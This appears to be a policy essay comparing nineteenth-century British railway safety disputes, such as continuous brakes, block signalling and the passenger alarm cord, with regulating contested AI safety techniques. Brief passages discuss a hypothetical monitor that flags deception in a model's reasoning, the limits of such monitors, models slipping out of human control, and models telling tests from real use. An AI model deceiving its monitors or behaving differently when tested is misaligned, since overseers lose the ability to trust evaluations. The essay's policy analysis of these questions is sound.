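# When should regulators require a safety technique that the industry says does not work? British railways and AI

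## What it means to require a disputed safety technique

Regulators of dangerous industries sometimes want firms to adopt a safety technique that the firms call unproven, harmful or premature. The regulator can compel them, try to persuade them, or wait for better evidence, and any of these can turn out badly. British railways have one of the longest records of such disputes. Governments now face similar disputes over artificial intelligence (AI), where developers and outside researchers disagree about which methods make the most capable systems safe.

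According to Hansard, the official record of debates, Viscount Sandon declined in the House of Commons on 13 June 1879 to require continuous brakes, which act along the whole train and which one person can work from one place. Sandon was President of the Board of Trade, the government department that oversaw the railways. He accepted its inspectors' judgment that continuous brakes might have prevented three quarters of the accidents they had reviewed from several years. But an Act passed the year before already required companies to report every six months how many of their engines and carriages had the brakes, and Sandon wanted to see the effect of that first.

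The three-quarters figure does not show whether this was a mistake, because requiring a brake and objecting to one can each mean several things.

### The choices open to a regulator

A regulator who believes a safety technique works can act on that belief in at least five ways. A technique requirement names the device or method a firm must use. A performance requirement sets a result, such as a stopping distance, and lets the firm choose the method. A disclosure requirement makes firms report what they do without telling them what to do. Under approval before use, a firm may not open, sell or release anything until an official agrees. Under liability after harm, the firm decides for itself what to do and compensates those it injures. The rules in this table are hypothetical and show how differently a regulator could respond to the same concern.

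| Choice | Railway rule | AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Technique requirement | Every passenger train must have a vacuum brake on every carriage. | Every developer must run a second model that reads the first model's reasoning and flags signs of deception. |
| Performance requirement | A train running at 50 miles an hour on level track must be able to stop within 300 yards. | A model must refuse at least 99 in 100 of the weapon-making requests in a test set that the regulator keeps secret. |
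| Disclosure requirement | Each company must publish every January the share of its carriages that have continuous brakes. | Each developer must publish the safety tests it ran on a model and their results. |
| Approval before use | No new type of engine may pull passengers until an inspector has tried it and signed a certificate. | No developer may release a model above a certain size until the regulator has examined it. |
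| Liability after harm | A company must compensate everyone hurt in a collision that better brakes would have prevented. | A developer must pay for the damage when its model helps someone carry out a cyberattack. |

Technique and performance requirements can be hard to distinguish in practice. The Mercatus Center, an American policy research centre, quotes a US court's 1988 remark that requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring cars to have lights. The Board of Trade's request was a borderline case. From 1877 it asked for brakes that were continuous and also automatic, meaning that they apply themselves if the train divides or the connection fails, but it named no maker. A law in those words would still be a technique requirement, because it would name a class of device and rule out all other brakes. A Royal Commission had proposed a looser requirement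 that same year, under which every train would carry enough brake power to stop within 500 yards in all circumstances, by whatever means the company chose.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, weigh specific rules against broad principles for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Specific rules make it clearer what a firm must do and are easier to enforce, but they also go out of date and encourage box-ticking. One sample rule in the chapter would require developers to use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. Schuett and colleagues advise governments to start mostly with principles, under close oversight, and to become more specific over time. They base this advice on stated assumptions, including that many safety practices are still new and that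 regulators have limited expertise, and they accept that more detailed rules might be better where the assumptions fail. A rule requiring a disputed technique might therefore be easier to justify for a regulator that has studied the technique for twenty years than for one that has just hired its first engineers.

A performance requirement lets firms change their methods, but it works only if someone can measure the result. A regulator can measure a train's stopping distance on a length of track, but the safety of an AI model has no comparable measure. The regulator therefore has to pick a proxy, such as the refusal rate in the table, and a firm can meet it without making its model safe. Sandon also worried that a legal minimum soon becomes the most that anyone attempts, so that if the law required trains to stop within 500 yards, no company would look for a brake that stopped one in 100.

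The American legal scholar Cary Coglianese sorts rules by whether they require means or ends, and by whether they address one cause of harm or the whole problem. His scheme includes the management-based rule, which requires a firm to study its own hazards and plan against them. Food processors in many countries work under such rules. This type of rule is a weak way to require a disputed technique, because a firm that does not believe in the technique can write a plan that leaves it out.

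Liability has a similar gap. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of frontier AI, gives three reasons why liability may fall short: models are so poorly understood that negligence is hard to prove, damages for the worst harms could bankrupt the company that owes them, and courts are unlikely to punish a firm for doing what the rest of its industry does. The last reason bears most directly on disputed techniques, because if every firm in an industry rejects a technique, each can point to the others in its defence. Victorian railway companies were slow to adopt continuous brakes even though they already paid compensation to injured passengers, an expense the chairman of the North Eastern Railway called an "ugly item" in the accounts.

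### Four things an industry may dispute

A company may raise any of four objections to a technique, and evidence that rebuts one may not rebut the others.

An industry may deny that a safety technique works at all. In 1879 a director of the London and North Western Railway told the Commons that automatic brakes would not prevent accidents and would some day lead to one. Trials can largely settle such a claim, provided the people running them have no stake in the outcome.

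The industry may instead accept that the technique works in a trial but doubt that it works in daily use. Another speaker in the same debate, in Hansard's *Commons Chamber*, dismissed brake trials held in "fair weather conditions", with officials and patentees standing by to make sure they succeeded. Only records of ordinary service, including failures, can settle this, and nobody has those records until somebody has used the technique widely. This objection is awkward for a regulator because companies can limit the evidence by declining to use the technique.

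Cost is a separate objection. One director estimated that fitting a single company's vehicles would cost £75,000 to £80,000, plus £5,000 or £6,000 a year for upkeep. A regulator can answer this objection only by comparing the deaths and injuries avoided with the money spent and with what else it could have bought, such as better signals.

The remaining objection is that the state should not choose the technique. Several speakers in 1879 wanted better brakes but argued that if the Board of Trade picked one, invention would stop and the companies would blame the Board after the next crash. Brake trials cannot settle this objection, because it concerns whether the state or the companies learn faster and who should answer for a failure. Unlike a technique requirement, a performance requirement meets much of the objection because it leaves the choice of technique to the companies.

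An AI developer could raise all four against the reasoning monitor in the table. It could say that the monitor misses deception, or that the monitor catches the deception researchers stage in a laboratory but not the kind that arises in use. It could also say that the monitor adds too much delay and uses too much computing power, or that the law would lock in a method that may be obsolete in a year. A regulator who hears only "it does not work" needs to ask which of these the developer means.

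### Why trains collided, and what the inspectors could do about it

A train is heavy and its steel wheels have little grip on steel rails, so it needs a long distance to stop. For much of the nineteenth century, most trains had only hand brakes, on the engine's tender and on one or two vans, and the driver whistled to tell the guards to apply theirs. Experiments in the 1870s showed that ordinary express trains travelling at 45 to 48 miles an hour took between 800 and 1,200 yards to stop, or up to about two thirds of a mile. According to a letter read out in the 1879 debate, drivers and guards had only guessed at the distance before then, and railway officials were not prepared for the results.

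Drivers often could not see that far ahead. On early lines, staff kept trains apart by time, holding each one at a station for a set number of minutes after the last had left. If the train in front slowed down or failed between stations, the driver behind had no way of knowing. The block system addressed this by using signals to keep two trains from being in the same section of line at once. Other collisions happened when a signalman wrongly set the points, the movable rails that send a train from one track to another, or gave a clear signal that did not match them. Interlocking addressed this with a mechanism that stops anyone from setting signals and points in conflict.

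Staff also broke rules. Colonel Rich, an inspector, reported after a fatal accident that companies let their staff ignore printed rules every day, including one against shunting within ten minutes of a passenger train's arrival. According to Hansard, Rich feared that companies issued such rules mainly to have something to show after an accident.

As early as 1841, railway accidents from causes beyond the passengers' control killed 24 people and injured 72. There were 29 such accidents that year, according to returns on The Peel Web, a history site.

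Parliament responded by giving the Board of Trade narrow powers to inspect railways. The *Railway Regulation Act 1840* let the Board appoint inspectors and demand returns, and it required companies to give a month's notice before opening a line, but it did not let the Board stop the opening. Under the *Railway Regulation Act 1842*, the Board could postpone an opening by up to a month at a time if an inspector reported in writing that unfinished works or track, or inadequate arrangements for working the line, made it dangerous. The Board could repeat the postponement until the danger was gone. A company that opened a line despite the order forfeited £20 a day. Companies also had to report within 48 hours any accident that seriously injured a member of the public.

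In 1871 Parliament extended the pre-opening check to additional lines, stations and junctions on existing railways. Section 4 of the *Regulation of Railways Act, 1871*, as published in the Irish Statute Book, allowed inspectors conducting an inquiry to enter any railway premises, summon any of the company's employees, and require answers and documents. Section 3 denied them any "powers of interference" in a company's affairs.

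An inspector could therefore delay the opening of a new line and explain a crash. For carriages already running on an open line, the inspector could recommend a better brake but not order one. Even the daily penalties needed a court to enforce them.

The inspectors had more influence than their written powers suggest. *The Board of Trade and the regulatory state* (Perri 6 and Eva Heims, 2024) describes how inspectors followed their predecessors' reasoning from case to case, until their decisions on new lines and accidents worked much like rules, although Parliament had given the Board almost no formal power to make rules. That influence was presumably strongest where a company needed the Board's consent, and companies did not need consent to keep running old carriages with poor brakes.

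### AI models, alignment, safeguards and evaluations

An AI model is a program that has learned to perform tasks from large amounts of data, whereas older software followed instructions that engineers wrote by hand. What a model learns is stored as a vast set of numbers, and even its developers often cannot predict from them how it will behave. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a model's propensity to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. A safeguard is a measure that makes harm less likely, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 leading models in 904 scenarios designed to show how they act when their values are under strain. An AI system scored the results,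 and the researchers checked its scoring against human judges.

### How far the railway comparison reaches

The railway record can show how firms and officials behave when they disagree about a safety technique, though it cannot show that any AI technique works. It runs from the first warnings to the years after legislation, so we can see how long persuasion took, whether publicity led the companies to act, and which objections later experience confirmed.

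The comparison is weakest on the evidence of harm. Railway accidents were frequent and visible, and inspectors could usually trace their causes. W. E. Baxter, the MP who raised the question of brakes in 1879, counted 1,234 accidents between 1870 and 1876 serious enough for the Board to investigate. Officials thought efficient brakes might have prevented 952 of them or made them less severe. This was a judgement, since nobody had run the same traffic with and without such brakes. But even if the inspectors were wrong about half of the 952, brakes would have mattered in more than a third of all the accidents.

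No such count exists for the worst harms that people fear from AI, such as an epidemic that someone starts with a model's help, or systems that slip out of human control. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence for some dangers, including harms from AI-generated media and weaknesses in computer security. For others, especially those that depend on future abilities, the evidence comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They call this the evidence dilemma, because a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed. Victorian officials faced a milder version. Each crash they failed to prevent killed at most some dozens of people, and they learned from it. A regulator cannot count on learning that way when the first clear case could be a catastrophe.

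Testing AI also differs from testing brakes. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which a brake could not do, and that results before release do not reliably predict the risk afterwards. The complaint about fair-weather trials therefore applies more strongly to AI evaluations than it did to brake trials.

The two cases also differ in who had to rely on forecasts. In 1879 the people who wanted to act had a long record of deaths and injuries to support them, while the companies argued largely from accidents that had not yet happened, such as an automatic brake failing at the wrong moment. With the gravest AI risks, both the danger and the side effects of the remedy are largely predictions. A regulator who cites the Board of Trade as a precedent for compulsion should consider how much of the Board's case rested on those 1,234 investigations.

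## Signalling and the passenger alarm: publicity and compulsion before 1878

When Sandon declined to require continuous brakes in 1879, he pointed to two improvements in signalling that had spread without a general law requiring them. A railway director in the same debate pointed to a passenger alarm that Parliament had required in 1868, with no lasting result. The two cases only partly support the conclusion both men drew, that publicity worked better than compulsion.

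### How the block system and interlocking prevent collisions

Staff who spaced trains by time let each one go at full speed ten minutes after the last had left. Under the block system, signalmen instead confirm that the line ahead is clear. *Is Lawrence Lessig's concept of "code v law" anticipated ...*, an essay that compares railway signalling with the regulation of the internet, explains the procedure. Each section of line has a signal box at either end. Before sending a train, the signalman at the near end uses a coded bell to ask his colleague at the far end whether the line is clear. If it is, the colleague turns an electric instrument to "line clear", which also shows on a dial in the near box. Only then does the first signalman clear the signal. When the train enters the section, he reports it, and his colleague turns the instrument to "train on line". It stays there until the train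 reaches the far box and the signalman sees the red lamp on the last vehicle, which proves that no carriages have broken away. He then reports the section empty, and another train may enter.

Under absolute block working, a second train was not allowed into a section of line until the signalman at the far end reported that the first had left it. Permissive block working allowed a second train in under caution, which gave up much of the protection. Even absolute working depended at first on people following the procedure, since a signalman could clear his signal without permission. Engineers later added an electric lock that held the signal lever until the signalman at the far end gave permission.

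Interlocking protects junctions, sidings and crossovers. The levers for signals and points sit in one frame, where a mechanism lets one lever block another. The signalman must set the points correctly before he can clear the signal, and he cannot move them while the signal is clear. In 1872 a collision at Kirtlebridge on the Caledonian Railway killed 11 people and injured 15. Captain Tyler, one of the inspectors, wrote in his report, quoted in Hansard, that station staff doing rough work were bound to make mistakes of that kind and that interlocking would render them "impossible or harmless".

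### Persuasion on old lines and compulsion on new ones

The Board of Trade recommended the block system to every company in a circular of 1854 and, according to Lord Buckhurst in Hansard, again in 1868 and 1869. Its inspectors repeated the advice in their accident reports. By 1872 companies used the block system on only about 4,500 of the country's 15,000 miles of railway and were installing it on another 187. In a report quoted in Hansard, Tyler complained that inspectors had recommended it for years "too much in vain".

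Few companies still denied that the block system worked. Sir Henry Selwin-Ibbetson, an MP who campaigned on railway safety, read evidence to the Commons in which managers and engineers from nearly all the large companies favoured both block working and interlocking. The remaining objections concerned cost and convenience. Lord Houghton told the Lords that the block system would be useless on lines with two or three trains a day. He also thought it would make trains slower and fewer, and that the English would rather run a small risk. Some directors resented the inspectors. Sir Edward Watkin complained to South Eastern shareholders of the "insolent interference" of military engineers who, he said, had never earned a shilling in commerce, although the South Eastern was among the companies that used the block system most fully.

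When a company wanted to open a new line, the inspectors could do more than advise. James Allport, manager of the Midland Railway, told a Commons committee in 1870 that his company had resisted interlocking and gave way only because the Board would not let it open a line without interlocking. Interlocking spread partly by this compulsion, reaching the existing network piece by piece as companies built extensions and, after 1871, new junctions and stations.

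In 1873 Buckhurst tried to compel the rest with a bill that would have required both systems on new railways at once and on all railways from the start of 1878. A Lords committee heard that a dozen companies were already introducing them and advised against proceeding that session. It proposed that the Board collect figures on progress so that Parliament could decide later whether to go further. Companies that reported slow progress therefore had reason to expect another bill.

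Parliament made the returns compulsory that August. The *Railway Regulation Act (Returns of Signal Arrangements, Working, & C.) 1873*, as published in the Irish Statute Book, required each company to report every February or pay up to £5 for each day it was late. A company had to count the places where a siding, crossover or other line met a passenger line, and state how many complied with the inspectors' "usual requirements" for interlocking and how many did not. It also had to list its absolute and permissive block mileage separately, so it could not pass off permissive block, the weaker system, as absolute.

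### How much of the rise the returns caused

Sandon gave the House figures for ten of the principal companies. In 1870 they had interlocked between 27 and 40 per cent of their points, and by the end of 1878 between 44 and 56 per cent. They worked between 16 and 77 per cent of their lines by absolute block in 1873, and between 67 and 94 per cent by the end of 1878. According to Hansard, he concluded that "the victory of the public has been won".

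He was nearly right about the block system but not about interlocking, because after eight years none of the ten companies had interlocked more than 56 per cent of its points. At their pace of about two percentage points a year, even the leader would have needed another two decades to finish. The figures are the lowest and highest among the ten, so they do not show the average or any one company's progress.

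The yearly returns cannot have started the rise. Six large companies that Selwin-Ibbetson examined increased their line under the block system from 617 miles in 1870 to 1,484 in 1871, two years before the Act. Sandon measured progress in interlocking from 1870 too, so he credited the returns with three years of progress that came before them.

Approval of new lines probably explains another part of the rise. If a company began with 27 per cent of its points interlocked, then added an eighth to its mileage and interlocked every new junction as the Board insisted, its share would rise to about 35 per cent without changing any of its old junctions. The ten companies' mileage grew by roughly an eighth, from 8,000 miles to just over 9,000. If most of that growth was newly built line, with as many points to the mile as the old, compulsion could account for nearly half of the rise from 27 to 44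 per cent.

Accidents pushed companies the same way. Selwin-Ibbetson counted, from the inspectors' reports, how many accidents they blamed on the lack of each safeguard.

| Year | Train accidents investigated | Lack of interlocking | Lack of block system | Insufficient brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 122 | 60 | 43 | 10 |
| 1871 | 159 | 53 | 32 | 6 |
| 1872 | 221 | 42 | 55 | 13 |

Chichester Fortescue, then President of the Board of Trade, attributed the jump in 1872 to more thorough reporting. The small numbers in the last column are surprising, given the officials' later estimate that better brakes might have mattered in about three quarters of accidents. The two counts probably measure different things. A better brake might have made a collision less severe even if the lack of a block signal caused it, so the same accident can count in favour of both remedies, and a regulator cannot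 add the two counts together.

Passenger numbers also rose, from 139 million in 1858 to 375 million in 1871, and the number of locomotives nearly doubled. With more trains on the same track, separating them by time intervals became more dangerous.

Compensation gave companies a financial reason to act, though a weaker one than Selwin-Ibbetson suggested. He compared six companies that made little use of the block system with five that used it widely. In 1871 the six paid £312,512 in compensation and the five paid £22,720, or about £50 and £14 for each mile of line. In 1870, however, the gap was much smaller, at about £48 and £35 a mile. He had also chosen the six partly because they had the most accidents, which would make them look worse whether or not the block system prevented accidents.

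Selwin-Ibbetson's cost estimates were also mixed. He put interest and upkeep on a complete block system at £19,924 a year for the Great Northern, which had paid £24,190 in compensation in 1871, and at £58,850 for the Midland, which had paid £46,670. Comparing the figures this way overstates the savings, because the block system could not have ended all compensation, but it also leaves out the cost of wrecked engines and carriages. He said the Midland was fitting the system on its main lines as fast as it could, so saving on compensation was probably not its only motive.

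Some of those involved said that publicity mattered. After Selwin-Ibbetson raised railway safety in 1871, one or two directors told him the debate had strengthened colleagues who wanted the block system but whose boards had overruled them because of the expense. The Duke of Richmond, who was President of the Board of Trade in 1868, said in Parliament, according to Hansard, that a company that ignored an inspector's recommendation would also suffer for it if a later accident came before a jury. Tennant, the director who brought up the passenger alarm in the 1879 debate, said companies had at first disliked the new safety appliances and had adopted them mainly because of the Board's pressure. He was arguing against compulsion, so he had a reason to praise persuasion, but this was still an awkward admission for a director.

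Publicity in this broad sense, including accident reports, debates and the threat of a bill, very likely hastened the adoption of both systems. It is harder to say how much the annual returns added. The best sign that they had an effect is that the lowest block figure rose from 16 to 67 per cent. The returns may have embarrassed the slowest companies into improving, but those companies also had the most room to improve.

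### The alarm that Parliament required in 1868

Most Victorian carriages had separate compartments and no corridor, so a passenger who was attacked or saw a fire could not reach the guard. A murder on a London train in 1864 brought the problem to public attention. Inventors offered many remedies, some of them poor. Scientific American's *Connection on English Railway Trains* mocked one in which a passenger "throttled by garotters" had to break a pane of glass and turn a handle to raise a signal, which worked only if the driver or guard happened to look back.

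Section 22 of the Irish Statute Book's *Regulation of Railways Act, 1868* required every passenger train that ran more than twenty miles without stopping to have "efficient means of communication" between passengers and staff, approved by the Board of Trade. A company that failed to comply faced a penalty of up to £10 for each case, and a passenger who raised the alarm without good reason faced one of up to £5. The section specified a result, but it set no test of efficiency and left the Board to judge each device.

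The Lords had noticed the difficulty. The Duke of Devonshire wanted the Board to "prescribe" a system, so that all companies would use the same one. Richmond refused, because the Board hardly knew which system was best and prescribing one would stop improvement. The Marquess of Salisbury, a railway chairman, asked what would happen if the companies proposed nothing, or if no efficient device existed. Richmond answered that under the clause companies "shall provide" one, and that experiments had satisfied him that such a device would work.

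Most companies adopted a cord that ran along the outside of the carriages just above the windows. To alert the guard, a passenger had to open the window, reach up and pull it. John Bright, President of the Board in April 1869, said in Hansard that a committee of leading railway managers had recommended the cord and that the Board thought it fair to give their choice a trial. The Board had received papers on some 200 inventions. It sanctioned an electric alarm for a few lines south of London, but companies whose carriages ran onto lines with the cord were to use it too.

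The start of the cord requirement slipped from April to July and then to August 1869. The day after it came into force, Bright conceded in Hansard that the Board could not say whether the approved systems would be satisfactory. Four days later H. B. Sheridan, an MP who had long pressed for an alarm, listed the objections in Hansard: infirm passengers could not reach the cord, it hung so slack that pulling it took considerable strength, and frost and snow might jam it. He added that Colonel Yolland, one of the Board's own inspectors, had strongly condemned the system.

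Two years later, in July 1871, Fortescue said in Hansard that the Board's inspectors had not reported on the cord in the last two or three years. Hansard also records that within weeks he sent one to investigate two alleged failures on the London and North Western. Tyler reported in August that the cord was cheap to install but hardly economical, and a year later that its working had "not been satisfactory". *Intercommunication in Trains*, a chapter of W. E. Langdon's 1877 textbook, quotes both reports along with Tyler's conditions for a good alarm. The alarm had to work after long disuse, in any weather, and equally well on long and short trains, and it had to survive carriages being attached and removed. If Sheridan's objections were right, the cord failed at least two of these conditions.

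### Why the requirement lapsed

Fortescue told the House in June 1872 that the cord had largely failed. According to Hansard, he explained that the Board could not devise or prescribe a replacement, and could only withdraw its approval and ask the companies to propose something better. He announced that approval would end on 1 January 1873, but postponed the date when the companies could not agree on a successor. That spring they tried an American arrangement, which ran the cord inside the carriages about three inches below the roof, and he sanctioned it for three months. In July, according to Hansard, he said that approval of the outside cord would end absolutely on 1 August and that he would accept the American one for the present.

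Electric alarms looked more promising. Sheridan had reported ten failures in 1,214 uses on the South Eastern. In the engineer William Preece's design, a wire ran the length of the train and connected matching batteries in the guards' vans. The batteries opposed each other equally, so no current flowed. A passenger who turned a handle connected the wire to earth through the wheels and rails, which upset the balance and rang every bell. An optional coupling also rang the bells if the train broke apart.

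But every carriage needed the wire and compatible couplings. Companies constantly exchanged carriages and divided trains on the way, so one company gained little by fitting a good alarm that its neighbours did not use. Of four electric systems that companies had introduced by 1873, only two remained in practical use by 1877, on the South Eastern and the London and South Western. The need for a common system favoured the cord at the start and made it hard to replace later.

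Once the Board withdrew approval, the duty to provide an approved alarm had little effect. Tennant told the House in 1879 that the section had become a "dead letter". Joseph Chamberlain, President of the Board in 1881, repeated in Parliament that he could only approve or reject what companies submitted. He mentioned the £10 penalty but did not name a company that had paid it. Earl Grey had warned the Lords in the 1868 debate that a law requiring engines to consume their own smoke was already a dead letter because nobody had the job of enforcing it.

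The outside cord remained in use after it had been condemned. In 1897, according to Hansard, an MP raised the case of a Great Eastern passenger who was assaulted and could not find the cord, then discovered at Liverpool Street that it was outside the carriage. The cord was succeeded by what railway managers called the brake system, in which the passenger's pull partly applies the train's continuous brake and so alerts the driver. By February 1900 almost all the principal companies had decided to adopt it, according to the President of the Board (Hansard, 1900). The brake system could hardly have been made a general requirement in 1868, because few British trains then had a continuous brake.

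### Why the alarm failed where signalling succeeded

When Parliament considered making the block system compulsory in 1873, some companies had used it for nearly twenty years. The Board had no comparable record for the cord when it gave its approval. Faults in an alarm also take longer to find, because passengers seldom pull it and a slack cord can go unnoticed until someone needs it, whereas signalmen use block instruments for every train and soon notice a defect. The Board could have made up for this with regular tests on ordinary trains, including long ones in winter.

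The Board had little time, but it bears some of the blame because Yolland had warned it. The Board approved the cord largely because the railway managers had agreed on it. Tennant used the alarm to argue against forcing brakes on the companies, but the companies had chosen the cord themselves, so the episode is poor evidence about what happens when a regulator overrules an industry. It is better evidence against approving a device because the industry can agree on it, and against a law that lets an official withdraw approval but not order a replacement.

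Leaving signalling to publicity also did harm. Between 1870 and 1872 the inspectors blamed 130 accidents on the lack of the block system and 155 on the lack of interlocking. No law could have prevented all of these, since companies needed time and money to install the equipment, but the Board had been recommending the block system since 1854. It already required interlocking on new lines, where the companies complained mainly about the expense. Parliament could have extended both requirements to busy existing lines in 1873 with far less risk than it took with the alarm.

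## What the brake trials showed, 1858 to 1877

The Board of Trade could support its case for the block system by pointing to lines that already used it, but it complained about brakes long before it had good measurements of their performance. In September 1858 it told the companies in a circular, quoted in Hansard, that most trains had too little brake power to prevent accidents, and that a driver warned of an obstruction needed to be able to stop before he reached it.

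In 1874, a carriage wheel broke near Shipton, outside Oxford, and wrecked a passenger train. Captain Tyler, the inspector, reported that continuous brakes could have stopped the train without casualties. Catskill Archive's *The Battle of the Brakes*, a chapter from an American book of 1879, dates the real start of the dispute over brakes from his report. The Royal Commission on Railway Accidents then arranged trials near Newark in June 1875.

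### How each brake worked and how it failed

All the rival brakes pressed blocks against the wheels. They differed in how the driver's command travelled along the train and in what happened if the connection broke.

On trains with hand brakes, the driver had only his whistle to tell the guard to brake. A train at 60 miles an hour covers 88 feet every second, so it travelled a long way before even an alert guard had screwed his brake on.

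The idea of a brake that applied itself was already old. Morse's *Railway Brakes* recounts that George Stephenson, the railway pioneer, believed self-acting brakes on every carriage would prevent almost all accidents. In 1853 James Newall of the Lancashire and Yorkshire Railway patented a brake in which a rod along the carriage roofs held back a spring on each carriage. If the train divided, the springs put the brakes on. Slack in the couplings limited the system to about five carriages.

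The London and North Western used the Clark and Webb chain brake, which drew its force from the moving train. As Selfe describes it in *On Railway Brakes*, a friction wheel connects a drum to a turning axle, and the drum winds up a chain that runs round pulleys on levers under each carriage. The tightening chain pulls the brake blocks onto the wheels. The pull weakened towards the far end of a long train. If the chain snapped, the carriages beyond the break had no brake, and Grace's Guide's *Clarke and Webb* notes that the system was not fail-safe.

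In the simple vacuum brake, a pipe ran from the engine to every carriage. To stop, the driver sent a jet of steam through a nozzle called an ejector, which sucked the air out of the pipe. On each carriage, the outside air then pushed in a piston or flexible diaphragm, which pulled the brake blocks against the wheels. Letting air back into the pipe released the brakes. A leak, such as a burst hose, therefore released the brakes or prevented them from working, and the driver might not find out until he needed to stop. In 1876, the simple vacuum brake failed on a train arriving at Communipaw in New Jersey. The train ran through the station and its engine fell into the river, though nobody died. George Westinghouse's first air brake, of 1869, had the same weakness, because it needed compressed air in the pipe to press the blocks on.

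The automatic vacuum brake uses a vacuum to hold the brakes off. The ejector keeps air out of the pipe throughout the journey. Each carriage has a piston with a vacuum both above and below it, so the piston drops under its own weight and the blocks hang clear. When the driver or guard lets air into the pipe, the air reaches the underside of the piston, but a small valve keeps it out of the space above. The difference in pressure lifts the piston and applies the brake. A leak or a broken coupling also lets air in, which stops the train. The main drawback was that each carriage needed a large cylinder, because atmospheric pressure is weak.

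Westinghouse's automatic brake, which he introduced in 1872, achieves the same result with compressed air. A steam pump on the engine keeps the pipe at 60 to 80 pounds per square inch. Each carriage has its own small reservoir of air, a brake cylinder, and a triple valve that connects them to the pipe. While the pressure in the pipe is high, the valve fills the reservoir and leaves the cylinder open to the atmosphere, so the brake is off. When the pressure drops, the air in the reservoir pushes the valve the other way and flows into the cylinder, which applies the brake. The pressure drops if the driver opens his valve, a hose bursts or the train divides.

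Automatic brakes could still fail. Staff closed cocks at the ends of a carriage before uncoupling it from a Westinghouse train, and if someone forgot to reopen one, the driver could not apply the brakes on the carriages behind it. On long descents, air leaked from the reservoirs and pistons of both automatic types, and according to Selfe neither could make up the loss while the brakes stayed on. A fault could also stop a train unnecessarily.

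Two accidents four months apart show what the automatic feature could do. In November 1876 a Pullman car derailed near Heeley at about 60 miles an hour. The train broke in two, the automatic brakes stopped the rear carriages just behind the derailed car, and nobody died. In March 1877 an engine derailed near Morpeth at about 25 miles an hour. That train had no automatic brake, and its carriages crushed one another, killing five passengers. Catskill Archive compares the two accidents, but the engine derailed at Morpeth and a carriage in the middle of the train derailed at Heeley, so the brake cannot explain the whole difference.

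### The Newark trials

Eight brakes competed at Newark. The companies supplied a specially prepared train for each, with an engine and thirteen carriages, and made about seventy runs over six working days. Two engineers appointed by the Commission supervised, helped by a party of Royal Engineers, while railway engineers and reporters watched. Electrical contacts placed every 200 feet along the rail recorded each train's progress.

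The first runs at Newark used hand brakes alone, and the trains took about 1,120 yards to stop from an average speed of 47 miles an hour. Such distances surprised railway officials, and an earlier test helps explain why. Around 1870 the engineer F. J. Bramwell stopped a 160-ton train from 40 miles an hour in 360 yards, using the ordinary brakes on the tender, two vans and one carriage. Steamindex's *Proceedings Institution of Mechanical Engineers*, a set of abstracts of engineering papers, records that he had a fine day and rails in "first-rate order" for braking. Even allowing for its lower speed, his train stopped in less than half the distance the Newark trains needed.

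The table lists one stop for each of the eight brakes. The last column adjusts the distances to a speed of 50 miles an hour, assuming that stopping distance grows with the square of speed.

| Brake | Speed (mph) | Distance (yards) | Rails | Adjusted to 50 mph (yards) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse automatic air | 52 | 304 | Dry | 281 |
| Clark hydraulic | 52 | 404 | Dry | 374 |
| Fay mechanical, similar to Newall's | 44.5 | 388 | Wet | 490 |
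| Smith simple vacuum | 49.5 | 483 | Dry | 493 |
| Barker hydraulic | 50.75 | 516 | Dry | 501 |
| Clark and Webb chain | 47.5 | 479 | Dry | 531 |
| Westinghouse vacuum | 52 | 576 | Wet | 533 |
| Steel and McInnes air | 49.5 | 534 | Wet | 545 |

The Westinghouse automatic brake clearly won. In its best run, according to Hansard, it stopped a Midland train of over 200 tons from 51½ miles an hour in 275 yards, with the help of sand on the rails and every other means available. The results for the six weakest brakes were too close to rank them with much confidence. Test conditions also differed, as three of the six ran on wet rails, and the Smith train weighed about 262 tons, compared with 186 for the Fay. But after the same adjustment for speed, even the worst of the eight brakes stopped its train in less than half the distance the hand-braked trains needed. The trials therefore gave strong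 evidence for continuous brakes in general and good evidence that the Westinghouse stopped trains faster than the rest.

Nearly two years passed before the Commission reported. Lord Colville told the Lords in May 1876 that companies could hardly be expected to fit all their vehicles while they waited for its conclusions, and Earl Cowper thought they might already have adopted a good brake if there had been no Commission. Earl De La Warr explained in Hansard that part of the delay arose because the chairman had accepted a post in India and had taken the draft report and the Commission's secretary with him as far as Port Said.

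### What the Commission's distances meant

The Commission concluded from the Newark results that a train on level track should be able to stop from 50 miles an hour within 275 yards in an emergency. At other speeds it allowed a distance nearly proportional to the square of the speed, or about 275 × (speed ÷ 50)² yards, because the brake has to remove the train's kinetic energy, which grows with the square of its speed. A train has four times as much energy at 40 miles an hour as at 20, so a constant braking force needs four times the distance to stop it.

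| Speed (mph) | Commission's distance (yards) | Hand brakes, scaled from Newark (yards) | Distance covered in one second (yards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 99 | 456 | 15 |
| 40 | 176 | 811 | 20 |
| 47 | 243 | 1,120 | 23 |
| 50 | 275 | 1,268 | 24 |
| 60 | 396 | 1,825 | 29 |

The figures for hand brakes are rough, because the distance a train travels while the guards respond increases only in proportion to its speed. Even so, a hand-braked express at 60 miles an hour probably needed about a mile to stop.

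The Commission's standard, a stop from fifty miles an hour within 275 yards, requires a deceleration of about 3.3 feet per second per second, or a tenth of the acceleration due to gravity. That figure is the square of the speed (73.3 feet per second) divided by twice the distance (825 feet). A train that meets the standard loses 2.2 miles an hour every second and stops in about 22 seconds. The hand-braked trains at Newark lost less than half a mile an hour every second and, at that rate, took more than a minute and a half to stop.

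A train at 50 miles an hour travels 24 yards during each second of delay, about 9 per cent of the permitted stopping distance of 275 yards. If guards took five seconds to hear the whistle and turn their handles, the train would travel 122 yards before any of their brakes acted. A stronger hand brake could not recover that distance. This was the main argument for letting the driver apply every brake himself.

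### Later experiments

In January 1876, before the Commission had reported, an express ran into a coal train at Abbots Ripton in a snowstorm, and another express struck the wreckage. In later trials on a line falling at 1 in 200, a train travelling at 45 miles an hour took 1,125 yards to stop with one manned brake van, 795 yards with two, and between 410 and 451 yards with a continuous vacuum brake. A driver who passed a warning signal in bad conditions could therefore be unable to stop in the distance that engineers had allowed.

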